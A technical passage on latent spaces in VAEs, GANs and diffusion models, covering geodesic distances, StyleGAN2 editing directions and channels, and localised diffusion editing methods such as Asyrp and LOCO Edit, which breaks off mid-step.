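The training objective of a standard VAE depends on the choice of latent axes, because the encoder gives each coordinate a separate spread and so cannot represent a tilted cloud of codes. Suppose that the face decoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to both outputs. The ideal cloud for any face then has a variance of 0.5 in a and 0.2 in b. In the rotated coordinates the same cloud is tilted, with a covariance of −0.15, and the best untilted substitute lowers the training objective by about 0.10 per face compared with the ideal cloud. Training therefore favours the original axes even though both decoders produce the same faces.

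This preference exists only because the output responds more strongly to b than to a. If it responded equally to both, the ideal cloud would be round, and any rotation would do equally well. The favoured axes may also not be the ones people have names for. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, cite a 2019 finding by Rolinek and colleagues that standard disentanglement methods work only with encoders of this restricted kind, and suggest that the methods' success may be an artefact of a poor approximation.

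The design of a network can also single out axes. In StyleGAN2, each of the 6,048 feature-map channels scales one feature map, and the network then applies a fixed rule to every number separately. Mixing the feature maps before this rule gives a different result from mixing them afterwards, so later weights cannot in general undo a rotation of the feature maps. By contrast, the random vector at the start goes through a layer of weights that could absorb any rotation. Individual channels are therefore more promising places to look for single attributes than coordinates of the random vector, although this does not guarantee that any channel controls one.

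### Distances along the decoded surface

A rotation keeps all straight-line distances the same, but other relabellings can change them. One example turns every point about the centre by 90 degrees times its squared distance from the centre. Each point stays the same distance from the centre and small patches keep their area, so the Gaussian distribution is unchanged, and a decoder that undoes the twist produces the same faces. But the point (1, 0) moves to (0, 1) while (2, 0) makes a full turn back to its starting position, so the distance between them grows from 1 to 2.24.

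Syrota and colleagues show a similar effect in models trained repeatedly on gene activity data from cells. Across runs, the cell types formed similar clusters, but the distances between clusters differed considerably.

They solve this by measuring latent distance through its effect on the output. A small latent step dz changes the output by J dz, where J is the Jacobian, and the squared length of that change is

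dzᵀ G dz, with G = JᵀJ.

The matrix G is the pullback metric. It measures how much a small latent step changes the output, and it can differ from point to point. With the quadratic term restored to the face model, hair brightness is 50 + 20b + 8a². A small increase in a changes the mouth at a rate of 10 and the hair at a rate of 16a, so the entry of G for steps in a alone is 10² + (16a)² = 100 + 256a². The same small step in a therefore changes the output almost twice as much at a = 1 as at a = 0.

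A geodesic is a shortest path under this ruler. From (−0.5, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.4), the straight latent path turns a frown into a smile but also darkens the hair slightly and then lightens it again. Its decoded length is about 10.98. The geodesic follows the curve b = 0.5 − 0.4a², which keeps the hair brightness at 60, and its decoded length is 10.

Syrota and colleagues proved that geodesic distances are identifiable. They considered two models, with decoders f₁ and f₂, that have exactly the same distribution of outputs. They assumed that the latent space is closed and bounded, different latent vectors decode to different outputs, every small latent step changes the output at a non-zero rate, and both decoders cover the same surface of outputs.

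1. Each point z in model 1 has one counterpart in model 2 that decodes to the same output, A(z) = f₂⁻¹(f₁(z)).
2. Since f₂(A(z)) = f₁(z), the chain rule gives J₂J_A = J₁, where J_A is the Jacobian of A and J₂ is evaluated at A(z).
3. Therefore J_Aᵀ G₂ J_A = (J₂J_A)ᵀ(J₂J_A) = J₁ᵀJ₁ = G₁, and each small step has the same length in both models.
4. Adding up small steps gives every path the same length as its counterpart, so the shortest paths also have equal lengths.

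Angles and volumes measured with G carry over in the same way. Straight-line distances in the latent space can be identifiable only if the decoded surface has no curvature, much as a flat map can show every distance at one scale only if the land is flat.

Two real training runs never have exactly the same output distribution, so Syrota and colleagues also tested how stable the distances are in practice. They trained 30 models from different seeds, measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each, and divided each distance's standard deviation across models by its mean. One test used three classes of handwritten digits and a model that meets all four assumptions. The other used celebrity photographs and a VAE with 64 latent coordinates, which is not guaranteed to give different outputs for different vectors.

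In both tests, geodesic distances varied less across models than straight-line distances. The t-statistics were −8.64 for the digits and −22.33 for the faces, where a negative value means that geodesic distances varied less. The article's p-values of 1.00 come from a test for a difference in the opposite direction. Syrota and colleagues also cite Moschella and colleagues (2022), who found straight-line distances stable enough to be useful.

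More stable distances do not necessarily make better edits. On the celebrity photographs, the pictures along a geodesic looked much like those along a straight line. Each geodesic also requires its own iterative search. The theorem covers the distance between two faces, but it supplies no preferred coordinates, so it can't be used to pick out which part of their difference is the smile.

### The result depends on how we compare outputs

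A distance can be identifiable and still be useless. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 1 between any two different points, which every training run would reproduce. The geodesic distance is more informative only if it uses a good measure of the difference between outputs. Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with units that make this measure easy to choose, but pixel brightness also has units, and it matches human perception poorly. Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares by one pixel switches every pixel between black and white, yet the pattern looks the same.

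*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) compares four kinds of path between images in the same StyleGAN2 generator. It replaces pixel distance with distance between the values that images produce inside an image classifier. If J_h is the Jacobian of those values with respect to the pixels, the latent metric becomes G = Jᵀ(J_hᵀJ_h)J. The paper combines several classifier layers in this way.

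| How the path measures distance | Zaher and colleagues' description of the images |
|---|---|
| Straight line in latent space | Distorted textures and unclear classes midway |
| Pixel distance | Incoherent blends of both images |
| Features of an ordinary classifier | Better, but with fading and sudden changes |
| Features of a robust classifier | Smooth and consistent |

A robust classifier is trained to resist tiny changes to its input that are meant to mislead it. The descriptions refer to sample images, but they show that the same generator can have very different geodesics depending on the chosen measure. The identifiability theorem applies to any smooth metric on the outputs and gives no reason to prefer one.

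The choice of distance measure can also reverse a comparison between editing methods. Zaher and colleagues looked for small edits that make a classifier change its answer, for example from cat to dog. On animal faces, an earlier method that minimises pixel distance moved images by 0.73 on one pixel measure, compared with 1.14 for theirs. When distance was measured with the features of a separate robust classifier, the earlier method moved images by 2.70 and theirs by 0.31. This second measure somewhat favours their method, which minimises the same kind of distance, though with a different classifier.

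A metric can help to recover axes as well as distances if we combine it with the probability density of the data. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, does this around one chosen point at a time. The method describes each nearby point by the direction and length of the geodesic leading to it, which leaves only a rotation of the axes undecided. To choose the rotation, it computes the matrix

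D = ∇² log ρ − Ric/3.

Here ρ is the data density measured with the metric, ∇² log ρ describes how its logarithm curves in each pair of directions, and Ric corrects for the curvature of the space. The method rotates the axes until all off-diagonal entries of D are zero, which is necessary for the coordinates to be independent. These axes are unique except for sign and order if the diagonal entries all differ.

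In the linear face model, whether the method recovers the mouth and hair axes depends on the metric. With ordinary distance in the latent space, both diagonal entries are −1, so every rotation works and the axes are arbitrary. With distance in the outputs, the mouth curve has a standard deviation of 10 and the hair brightness has one of 20, so the entries are −0.01 and −0.0025. Because they differ, the method recovers the two axes. If we measured the mouth curve in units half as large, its standard deviation would also be 20, the entries would be equal, and the axes would be arbitrary again.

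Cunningham tested the method on synthetic data from four kinds of space with 32 or 36 dimensions, including a sphere and a flat space. Its coordinates had a correlation of 1.00 with the true factors, regardless of how the observations were written. Standard linear ICA scored between 0.38 and 0.99 and a non-linear version between 0.35 and 0.90, depending on the space and how the observations were written. The test suited the new method because Cunningham generated the data from geodesics around a known point and supplied the correct metric and density. Recovery failed when the data extended so far from that point that geodesics no longer gave each observation a unique position, and it worsened when the diagonal entries of D were nearly equal. Cunningham considers the exact method too computationally demanding for typical pretrained networks, because it requires third derivatives of the encoder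 and a formula for the data density.

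## Directions and channels in GANs

Training can leave the axes of a latent space arbitrary, but researchers can still search a trained model for directions and channels that each control one attribute. They did most of this work on GANs, roughly between 2019 and 2023, mainly with pictures of faces.

### The four spaces of StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2 starts from a vector z of 512 numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, in a space called Z. An eight-layer mapping network turns z into another 512-number vector, w, in a space called W. The generator for 1024 by 1024 pixel images has 18 layers, which normally all receive the same w. Giving each layer its own w allows 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers to vary separately, and this larger space is called W+. Each layer then multiplies its w by a learned matrix and adds learned constants to get the values of its channels. The 9,088 channel values across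 all layers make up the space S, which Wu and colleagues named StyleSpace.

In normal use, StyleGAN2 computes all the channel values from a single w, so its pictures come from a flat 512-dimensional slice of S. Changing one channel almost always moves the point off that slice. Edits in S or W+ can therefore produce pictures that no single w could, but these may not look right. When Wu and colleagues gave each layer a different random w, the pictures were somewhat less natural than those made from a single w.

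W is usually easier to edit than Z because the distribution of z has a fixed shape. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) models the score of an attribute as proportional to nᵀz, where n is a unit vector and nᵀz measures how far z lies along it. The coordinates of z are independent and have equal variance, so the correlation between two such scores is n₁ᵀn₂, the cosine of the angle between their directions. Suppose age and glasses have a correlation of 0.4 in the training photographs. If the attributes follow this model, a GAN that reproduces the correlation must place the two directions about 66 degrees apart. Moving 2 units in the age direction then raises the glasses score by 0.8 standard deviations.

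The vectors w can have any distribution that the mapping network can produce. For example, the network can produce many vectors for old people with glasses and few for young people with glasses, while the directions for age and glasses stay at right angles. Age and glasses are then correlated through how often each vector occurs, and moving in the age direction need not add glasses.

Wu and colleagues' DCI scores, which measure how closely single coordinates match single attributes, rise from Z to W and again from W to S:

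| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Z has a low disentanglement score partly because nothing makes the attributes align with the coordinate axes of a Gaussian. Informativeness depends less on the axes, and its rise from 0.72 for Z to 0.97 for W suggests that the attributes are also easier to predict from w than from z. In a separate comparison, on pictures made with a different random w in each layer, S scored 0.63 for disentanglement and W+ scored 0.54.

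### A direction from a classifier's boundary

Shen and colleagues call their method InterFaceGAN. They first applied it to PGGAN, an older GAN that has no mapping network and feeds z only into its first layer. The method has five steps:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random latent vectors.
2. Score every face for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses, using a network trained on labelled photographs.
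3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and set 30% of them aside for testing.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds a flat boundary between the latent vectors of the two groups.
5. Take the direction n of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, and edit a face by changing z to z + αn.

The boundaries correctly classified 95.6% to 100% of the test faces, which were all clear cases, and 75.3% to 90.3% of the 480,000 faces outside the two groups. The edits are stronger evidence than this accuracy because they are interventions. Moving z along n changed the chosen attribute gradually, although the classifier was trained only on the two extremes. The pose direction could turn a face into profile, a view that was rare in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues also found a direction that repaired some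 visual errors, using 4,000 faulty pictures that they had labelled by hand.

For a random z, nᵀz has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying outside the range from −5 to 5. When Shen and colleagues moved faces beyond this range, the results no longer looked like the original person.

### Attributes that are correlated in the photographs

In PGGAN, the angles between the directions closely follow the correlations in the generated faces, as the formula for Z predicts:

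| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and age | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In *InterFaceGAN*, a longer study, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) also scored the real photographs used to train PGGAN, a collection of celebrity portraits called CelebA-HQ. The correlations between attributes were very close to those in the generated faces. Much of the leakage therefore comes from the data, where older men are more likely to wear glasses. Correlations can differ between collections. For example, smile and gender are uncorrelated in CelebA-HQ but correlated in FFHQ, the photographs used to train StyleGAN.

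One remedy is to remove from a direction the part that points along another direction:

n₁′ = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂.

The new direction is at right angles to n₂, so in the linear model it leaves the second score unchanged. It also has a smaller effect on the first score. The gender and glasses directions have a cosine of 0.52, so each unit of α now raises the glasses score by 1 − 0.52² = 0.73 of the original amount. In sample faces from PGGAN, moving along the projected direction added glasses without visibly changing age or gender.

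Projection protects only the attributes someone has chosen and measured. In one example where age and gender stayed fixed, adding glasses mixed the hair with the background. Shen and colleagues suggest that another direction, found with a background classifier, might prevent this.

Projection hardly changes the directions that InterFaceGAN finds in W, because nearly all of them are already at right angles to each other. But editing age in W still added glasses, and Shen and colleagues concluded that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that already includes glasses. Right angles between fitted directions ensure that editing one attribute won't change another only if the directions correctly describe how the scores change. The 2020 study suggests that linear boundaries may be inaccurate in W, whose distribution is more complicated than a Gaussian.

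Most of the StyleGAN edits preserved identity better in W than in Z. Editing age changed identity by 0.47 in Z and 0.28 in W, as measured by a face-recognition network on a scale from 0 to 1. Editing smile, gender or glasses also changed identity less in W, but editing pose changed it slightly more.

Another remedy is to apply a direction in only some of the generator's layers, which is an edit in W+. With layers numbered from 0, pose responded mainly to edits in layers 0 and 1, gender to layers 2 and 3, and smile to layers 2 to 5. Edits in layers 8 to 17 barely affected any of the five attributes. But using fewer layers did not always reduce leakage relative to the intended change. Applying the smile direction in layers 4 and 5 alone cut both by about half, raising the smile score by 0.24 instead of 0.50 and changing identity by 0.10 instead of 0.21.

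### Directions found without labels

InterFaceGAN can find only attributes for which someone has a classifier or labels. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, look instead for the directions in which w varies most, using principal component analysis (PCA). They draw a million random vectors z, compute the w for each, and subtract the average. The first component is the direction in which these vectors vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. An edit is

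w′ = w + Vx,

where the columns of V are the components and x holds one slider value for each. A person then tries the sliders and names the ones with a recognisable effect.

In the StyleGAN2 face model, the first 100 of the 512 components cover 85% of the variation in w and describe nearly all of a face's appearance. In all the models Härkönen and colleagues tried, large changes of viewpoint and shape occurred only in about the first 20 components. The second component for faces mixes head rotation with gender. The sample pictures suggest that applying it to only the first three layers makes the edit cleaner, giving a fairly pure rotation.

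Härkönen and colleagues compared the components with random directions in a model that generates cats. When they randomised the first eight principal coordinates and fixed the other 504, the pose and camera angle changed while the colours and appearance stayed roughly the same. Randomising the coordinates along eight random directions changed almost nothing. This second result is weak evidence by itself, because eight random directions carry on average only 1.6% (8/512) of the variation, much less than the first eight components. The separation of pose from appearance is more convincing, since greater variation alone would not produce it.

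The useful range differs greatly between components. About the first ten work well up to 2 standard deviations from the average, beyond which the pictures become unrealistic. A later component that controls the roundness of the face works up to 20 standard deviations.

These directions also reflect correlations in the training photographs. The edit that made a car sportier also put it on an open road, probably because advertisements show sports cars that way, and the edit that rotated a dog often opened its mouth too. Some edits work only on certain faces. The wrinkle edit had no significant effect on children's faces, and the makeup edit had little or no effect on male faces.

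In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled, and that replacing PCA with independent component analysis improved them. PCA only makes the coordinates uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence.

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, do not need any generated samples. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the first step that acts on the latent vector, y = Az + b. Adding αn to z changes y by αAn, whatever the starting point. SeFa looks for the direction n of length 1 that makes the squared length of this change, ‖An‖², as large as possible for a given α. To include the condition nᵀn = 1, we maximise nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives

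AᵀAn = λn.

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, the vectors that this matrix stretches without turning. For each of them, ‖An‖² equals the eigenvalue λ, so SeFa ranks the eigenvectors from largest λ to smallest. In StyleGAN, w replaces z, and A maps w to channel values for all layers or a chosen group. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is roughly PCA on the weights, while GANSpace is PCA on the latent vectors.

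In the linear face model, where mouth curve is 10a and hair brightness is 50 + 20b, AᵀA has 100 and 400 on its diagonal, so SeFa would list the hair direction first. AᵀA is the pullback metric of this first step alone. In a real generator, later layers can strengthen or weaken the change, so a large eigenvalue does not guarantee a large change in the picture.

SeFa can miss attributes that change little. It found no separate direction for glasses in PGGAN, which Shen and Zhou attribute to glasses not being a large variation. The direction they list for glasses raises the gender score (higher means more masculine) by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by only 0.09, the same figures as for their gender direction. InterFaceGAN, which uses labels, did better, but its glasses direction still raised the gender score by 0.37, compared with 0.24 for the glasses score, although the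 two scores may not be on the same scale.

### Single channels that act on one part of the picture

A direction in W usually changes many channels at once, so Wu and colleagues examined the channels of StyleGAN2 one at a time. Each channel scales a feature map by the same number at every position in the picture. This design doesn't confine a channel to a region such as the mouth or the hair, so its effect can be local only if the feature map affects the picture mainly in one place.

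Wu and colleagues sampled 1,000 style codes, each a full set of channel values for one picture. For every code and channel they computed a gradient map, which records how fast each part of the picture changes for a small change in the channel, on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. A segmentation network labelled each cell as hair, mouth or another region. Their overlap score keeps as many of a channel's most responsive cells as the region contains:

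overlap = (kept cells inside the region) / (cells in the region)².

The overlap score favors small regions. Suppose a mouth fills 40 cells and 30 of a channel's 40 most responsive cells fall inside it. The overlap is 30/(40 × 40), or about 0.019. If hair fills 300 cells and 225 of the 300 most responsive cells fall inside it, the match is equally good, but the overlap is only 225/(300 × 300), or 0.0025. Even one cell inside a region of ten cells would score 1/(10 × 10), or 0.01, so an accidental match with a small region can beat a good match with a large one. Wu and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring the same region to have the highest overlap in most of the 1,000 pictures, and no other region to have it more than half as often.

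| Model | Feature-map channels | Channels that act locally | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | 7.8% |

Most of the local channels were in the middle layers. In the face model, 34.9% of them acted on clothes and 21% on hair. In the car model, 33.1% acted on windows and 27.3% on wheels, and in the bedroom model, 27.6% acted on the bed. None of the face model's 3,040 colour-output channels acts locally. Changing them altered colours but not shapes, mainly at the centre of the subject for the early layers and over the entire picture for the late ones.

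A small change to any of the 1,871 channels has a local effect, but most of these channels may not be useful controls. Wu and colleagues looked at the most localised channels for nine areas of the portrait and judged which ones controlled something meaningful. They accepted 37 of the 45 channels (82%) in the top five for each area, 62 of 90 (69%) in the top ten and 103 of 180 (57%) in the top twenty. Among the top twenty, the number accepted ranged from 19 for eyebrows to six each for eyes and ears.

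Wu and colleagues also searched for channels that control a chosen attribute. They took 1,000 generated faces that strongly showed the attribute and measured how far each channel's value was from its average over all faces, in standard deviations. For each channel, they divided the size of the mean difference by the spread of the differences across the examples. A channel ranks high if its value differs from the average in the same direction and by a similar amount in all the examples.

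Inspecting the top 30 channels for each of 26 attributes revealed at least one single-channel control for 16 of them, including smiling, grey hair and glasses. For 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel was such a control. In tests on three attributes, ranking channels with just 20 examples put a verified channel in the top five more than 92% of the time, as long as the search covered only channels active in the relevant area.

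The ten attributes without a clean single-channel control include "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". Looking young involves several visible traits, and the model has separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses. Correlations from the data can also persist in a single channel. For example, the channel that adds earrings is still entangled with gender.

Wu and colleagues compared their channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN directions on gender, grey hair and lipstick, three attributes that all the methods could edit. The single channels had lower Attribute Dependency, meaning less leakage into other attributes, at every strength up to one standard deviation of the target score. They also changed identity less, as measured by a face-recognition network. These edits move outside the part of S that the model normally uses, yet the faces looked realistic at these strengths. Larger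 steps can distort them, as in Pajouheshgar and colleagues' samples of mouths and hair.

### Other ways to change one part

GAN Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2019) also uses a segmentation network to connect parts of a generator with objects. *Editing in Style* (Collins, Bala and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as adding or removing an object by changing activations at chosen positions in a layer. The edit is local largely because the user chooses where to make it. A StyleSpace channel has no position setting, so its local effect is better evidence of how the generator has organised the picture.

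Collins and colleagues copy a part from one generated picture, the reference, into another, the target. They group the activations of one layer into clusters and find that the clusters match objects and parts, such as eyes, noses and mouths in faces, or beds, pillows and windows in bedrooms. They then compute how much each channel contributes to each cluster. If σ is the value of a channel, the edit is

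σ_new = σ_target + q(σ_reference − σ_target),

where q is between 0 and 1. The method sets q to 1 for the channel most specific to the wanted part, then for the next, and stops when the estimated effect on the rest of the picture reaches a limit.

Across 50,000 edited faces, changes to eyes and mouths were very local, but changes to noses also slightly altered other parts of the face. For the same change in the part, choosing channels one after another altered the rest of the picture less than adjusting all of them at once. The method needs a reference picture with the desired part, and it does not always copy that part faithfully. In bedrooms, for example, the copied windows could differ from the originals.

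Pajouheshgar and colleagues search for local directions with a method called LELSD, which maximises the share of change that falls inside a mask, summed over the generator's layers. It uses 800 random latent vectors and takes about two minutes per part. It works with any GAN and can combine many channels. The mask specifies where the picture should change but not how, so a hair direction might alter style, colour or both. To get several distinct edits of the same part, they penalise correlations between the directions. Because the search favours local edits, its success shows that the generator allows such directions, but not that they are common.

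Some attributes need several channels. Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, note that changing skin texture alone makes an incomplete "young" edit, because hair and eyebrows matter too. For the mouth region, they found that the 200 most responsive of the 9,088 channels account for 40.6% of the total response. Control is therefore concentrated in a small part of S, but that part still contains many channels. Yan and colleagues edit a few channels of one layer together, and describe balancing their strengths as an open problem. In one example, moving all the channels along the gradient severely distorted the face.

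### How far the evidence extends

Faces are an easy case because each FFHQ photograph shows one face in a standard position. GANSpace found no direction that shifts a face sideways, since horizontal position hardly varies in the photographs. The alignment also makes the overlap score ambiguous, because a channel that matches the mouth in most pictures may act on the mouth wherever it appears or only on the lower middle of the image.

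Cars and bedrooms are a better test of whether channels follow an object, because wheels and beds appear in different places. A smaller share of channels acts locally in those models, but the comparison is rough because the models also produce images of different sizes and their region labels come from a different segmentation network. Collins and colleagues provide more direct evidence that channels can follow an object, since their method transferred the look of a bed between rooms seen from very different viewpoints.

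People decide which edits are meaningful, and they can disagree about how many distinct controls there are. Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, consider many channels redundant, noting that more than 300 control hair. They group channels that make similar edits and choose a varied selection from the groups. However, Wu and colleagues judged that each channel they had found for bangs and receding hairlines controls a different hairstyle. The grouping may not settle the disagreement, because it compares maps of where pictures change, and two different hairstyles can change the same area.

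The channels are also specific to one trained network. In Wu and colleagues' face model, channel 286 of layer 11 controls grey hair. Reordering the feature maps in a layer, and the connected weights to match, leaves the generator's pictures unchanged, so a network from another training run could control grey hair with a different channel. It might also have no single channel for grey hair.

Odendaal, Kaushik and Halverson (2025), in *DragGANSpace*, used two StyleGAN2 models, one for dogs and one for cats, whose latent spaces do not correspond. They edited a picture of a dog, then searched the cat model for the latent vector whose output was closest to the edited picture. Changes to fur colour and background carried over, but finer changes to facial expression did not. The test transferred pictures instead of directions, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a direction from one model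 would work in another.

### GAN editing in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on editing with GANs is largely research on methods. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey of GANs trained on small datasets, still describes GANSpace as a way to control them. In 2026, Zaher and colleagues used StyleGAN2 to find small edits that change a classifier's output, which can help explain what the classifier responds to.

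Odendaal and colleagues used PCA to speed up DragGAN, a tool that lets a user drag a point in a picture to a new position while a search adjusts the latent vector. The gain was modest. With edits in the first three layers, the best setting with PCA took an average of 19 search steps, compared with 17 without PCA, but PCA scored better on similarity to the original picture divided by computing time.

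## Editing one area of an image in a diffusion model

A GAN turns one latent vector into an image in a single pass, but a diffusion model computes a new noisy image at every step. An edit in a diffusion model therefore has to specify a step as well as a region and a direction.

### One picture, many latent vectors

During training, a diffusion model receives images mixed with Gaussian noise:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

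Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and t is the noise level, which runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise) while α_t falls from 1 to 0. The network learns to estimate the noise from x_t and t. Subtracting its estimate ε_θ gives a prediction of the clean image,

f_t(x_t) = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t.

At high noise levels, many different images could lie behind x_t. The prediction is close to their average, so it looks blurred. To reach a lower noise level s, a common procedure called DDIM mixes the prediction with the estimated noise again:

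x_s = √α_s · f_t(x_t) + √(1 − α_s) · ε_θ(x_t, t).

DDIM adds no fresh noise, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture. Running the steps backwards turns a real photograph into a noisy image from which DDIM can regenerate approximately the same photograph.

A text-to-image model also feeds the prompt to the network at every step. It usually estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and amplifies the difference between the two estimates. The same x_t can therefore lead to different pictures under different prompts.

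*Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) concludes that a diffusion model has a separate latent space for each step. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) first treats the starting noise as the latent space, then extends the analysis to images at all noise levels.

For a fixed prompt, the starting noise determines the whole picture, but it is a poor place to make edits. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) notes that the noise space is not low-dimensional, unlike the latent spaces of GANs. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports that moving along a direction from the starting noise produces "weird changes", and small moves can change the picture abruptly. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that the Jacobian from starting noise to picture also takes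 a lot of computation, because it runs through the whole chain of perhaps 100 denoising steps. Many editing methods therefore change a noisy image at one intermediate noise level, or the activations inside the network.

### A mask gives a place but no meaning

In a latent diffusion model, x_t is a noisy version of the compressed grid. Each cell matches a patch of the picture, apart from the faint wider effects that Bradbury and Zhong measured, so a user can select the mouth in any image by marking the cells that cover it, without any search.

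The mask determines which cells to change, but not how to change them. The same cell can hold part of a mouth in one picture and part of the sky in another, so there is no reason to expect that adding one fixed vector to it will produce a smile. Meaningful directions have to come from the trained network. A local edit of an attribute therefore needs both a direction and a way to confine the change, such as a mask.

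### The bottleneck layer

Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to a small grid with many values per cell and then enlarges it again. In a standard model for 256 × 256-pixel pictures, the narrowest layer, or bottleneck, has 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 values, compared with 196,608 in the picture. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) named this layer's activations h-space and proposed looking for directions there.

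Their method, Asyrp, adds a shift Δh to the bottleneck activations h_t at a series of steps. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the procedure, which uses the shifted activations for the predicted image and the original ones for the noise term:

x_s = √α_s · f_t(x_t, h_t + Δh) + √(1 − α_s) · ε_θ(x_t, h_t).

The DDIM formula shows why this asymmetry helps. If α_t is 0.50, α_s is 0.52 and the shift changes the noise estimate by δ, the first term changes by −0.72δ. If the second term used the shifted activations too, it would change by +0.69δ and cancel nearly all of the edit. Shifting only the first term makes the immediate change about 25 times larger than shifting both.

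*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) compared sample edits with and without Asyrp's asymmetry. Without it, a larger shift gave very similar results and avoided the second pass through the network that Asyrp needs at each step. The meaning of the edit therefore seems to come from the direction in h-space, while the asymmetry mainly amplifies the edit.

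According to Kwon and colleagues, a given shift has the same effect on different images, its effect grows in proportion to its size, and it works across noise levels. They applied the method to three U-Net designs and to pictures of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) later found a similar stability for artistic style, with the h-space vectors of different artists' pictures staying in separate clusters as noise increased. But style affects the whole picture, and methods based on h-space have mostly produced global edits.

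### Directions for one image at one noise level

Park and colleagues find directions in the noisy image x_t without labels, by asking which small changes affect h_t most. If J is the Jacobian of h_t with respect to x_t, a singular value decomposition writes it as

J = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

The vectors vᵢ are orthonormal, and so are the vectors uᵢ. A small move along vᵢ moves h_t σᵢ times as far along uᵢ. The first direction, v₁, has the largest σ. SeFa does the same calculation on the first layer of a GAN, where one matrix applies to every latent vector. A U-Net is non-linear, so its Jacobian and the resulting directions depend on the image, the noise level and the prompt.

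The method edits the image once, at a single noise level. Adding v directly sometimes left noise in the finished picture, so Park and colleagues instead add a multiple of ε_θ(x_t + v) − ε_θ(x_t). A person then looks at the results and names each edit. The prompt used to compute the Jacobian can also give the directions a meaning. With the prompt "Lion", the top three directions all made the animal in the picture more like a lion.

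To reuse a direction v on another image, Park and colleagues convert it to the corresponding direction u in h-space, project u onto the leading directions of the other image, and convert the result back. This works only if the two images have similar sets of directions. They report that the sets become less similar as the model removes noise, so reuse should be easiest at high noise levels, where edits affect coarse features. The directions at different noise levels resembled one another on collections of aligned faces or flowers, but not on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs.

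### Reusable directions from prompts

*SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) derives directions from pairs of prompts, so nobody has to interpret them afterwards. It runs Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on "a portrait of a woman" and "a portrait of a man", records the h-space activations for each, and subtracts one set from the other. Because these activations are noisy and change from step to step in ordinary generation, SCALEX adds a small trained component that makes the model predict the finished image in one pass, and records the activations during that pass. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, each prompt takes about 1.1 seconds.

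Adding the difference in h-space turned sample pictures of a king, a farmer and a scientist into pictures of women. The direction also worked in the unmodified model. These edits change the face, hair and clothes together. Zeng and colleagues give examples of the edits but do not measure leakage.

They measured the model's gender associations for ten professions by comparing a neutral prompt's distance from its female version with its distance from its male version. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, "pilot" leaned most towards the male version, and women appeared in 1.67% of the pictures generated from neutral pilot prompts. "Teacher" was almost equally distant from both versions, and women appeared in 58.33% of its pictures. The distances did not rank the professions perfectly. "Doctor" leaned slightly further towards the male version than "chef", yet 45% of the doctors and only 11.67% of the chefs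 were women. Distances in h-space therefore help predict what the model will draw, but this does not test whether a direction changes gender alone.

### LOCO Edit

LOCO Edit, a method from 2024, uses a mask to find a direction. In *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with the predicted clean image f_t(x_t) instead of h-space, because a mask can mark an area of the predicted image but not a part of the bottleneck. On a small model, they also found that the prediction responds much less to changes in h_t than to changes in x_t.

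The edit has five steps:

1. Run DDIM backwards to bring the photograph to a middle noise level, usually between 0.5 and 0.7. This gives x_t.
2. Predict the clean image f_t(x_t) and use the mask to separate the pixels to be edited from the rest.
3. Let J_in be the Jacobian of the pixels inside the mask with respect to the whole of x_t. Compute its five leading right singular vectors and choose one of them as v.
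4. Let J_out be the Jacobian of the pixels outside the mask. Put its five leading right singular vectors into the columns of a matrix V_out, remove them from v with

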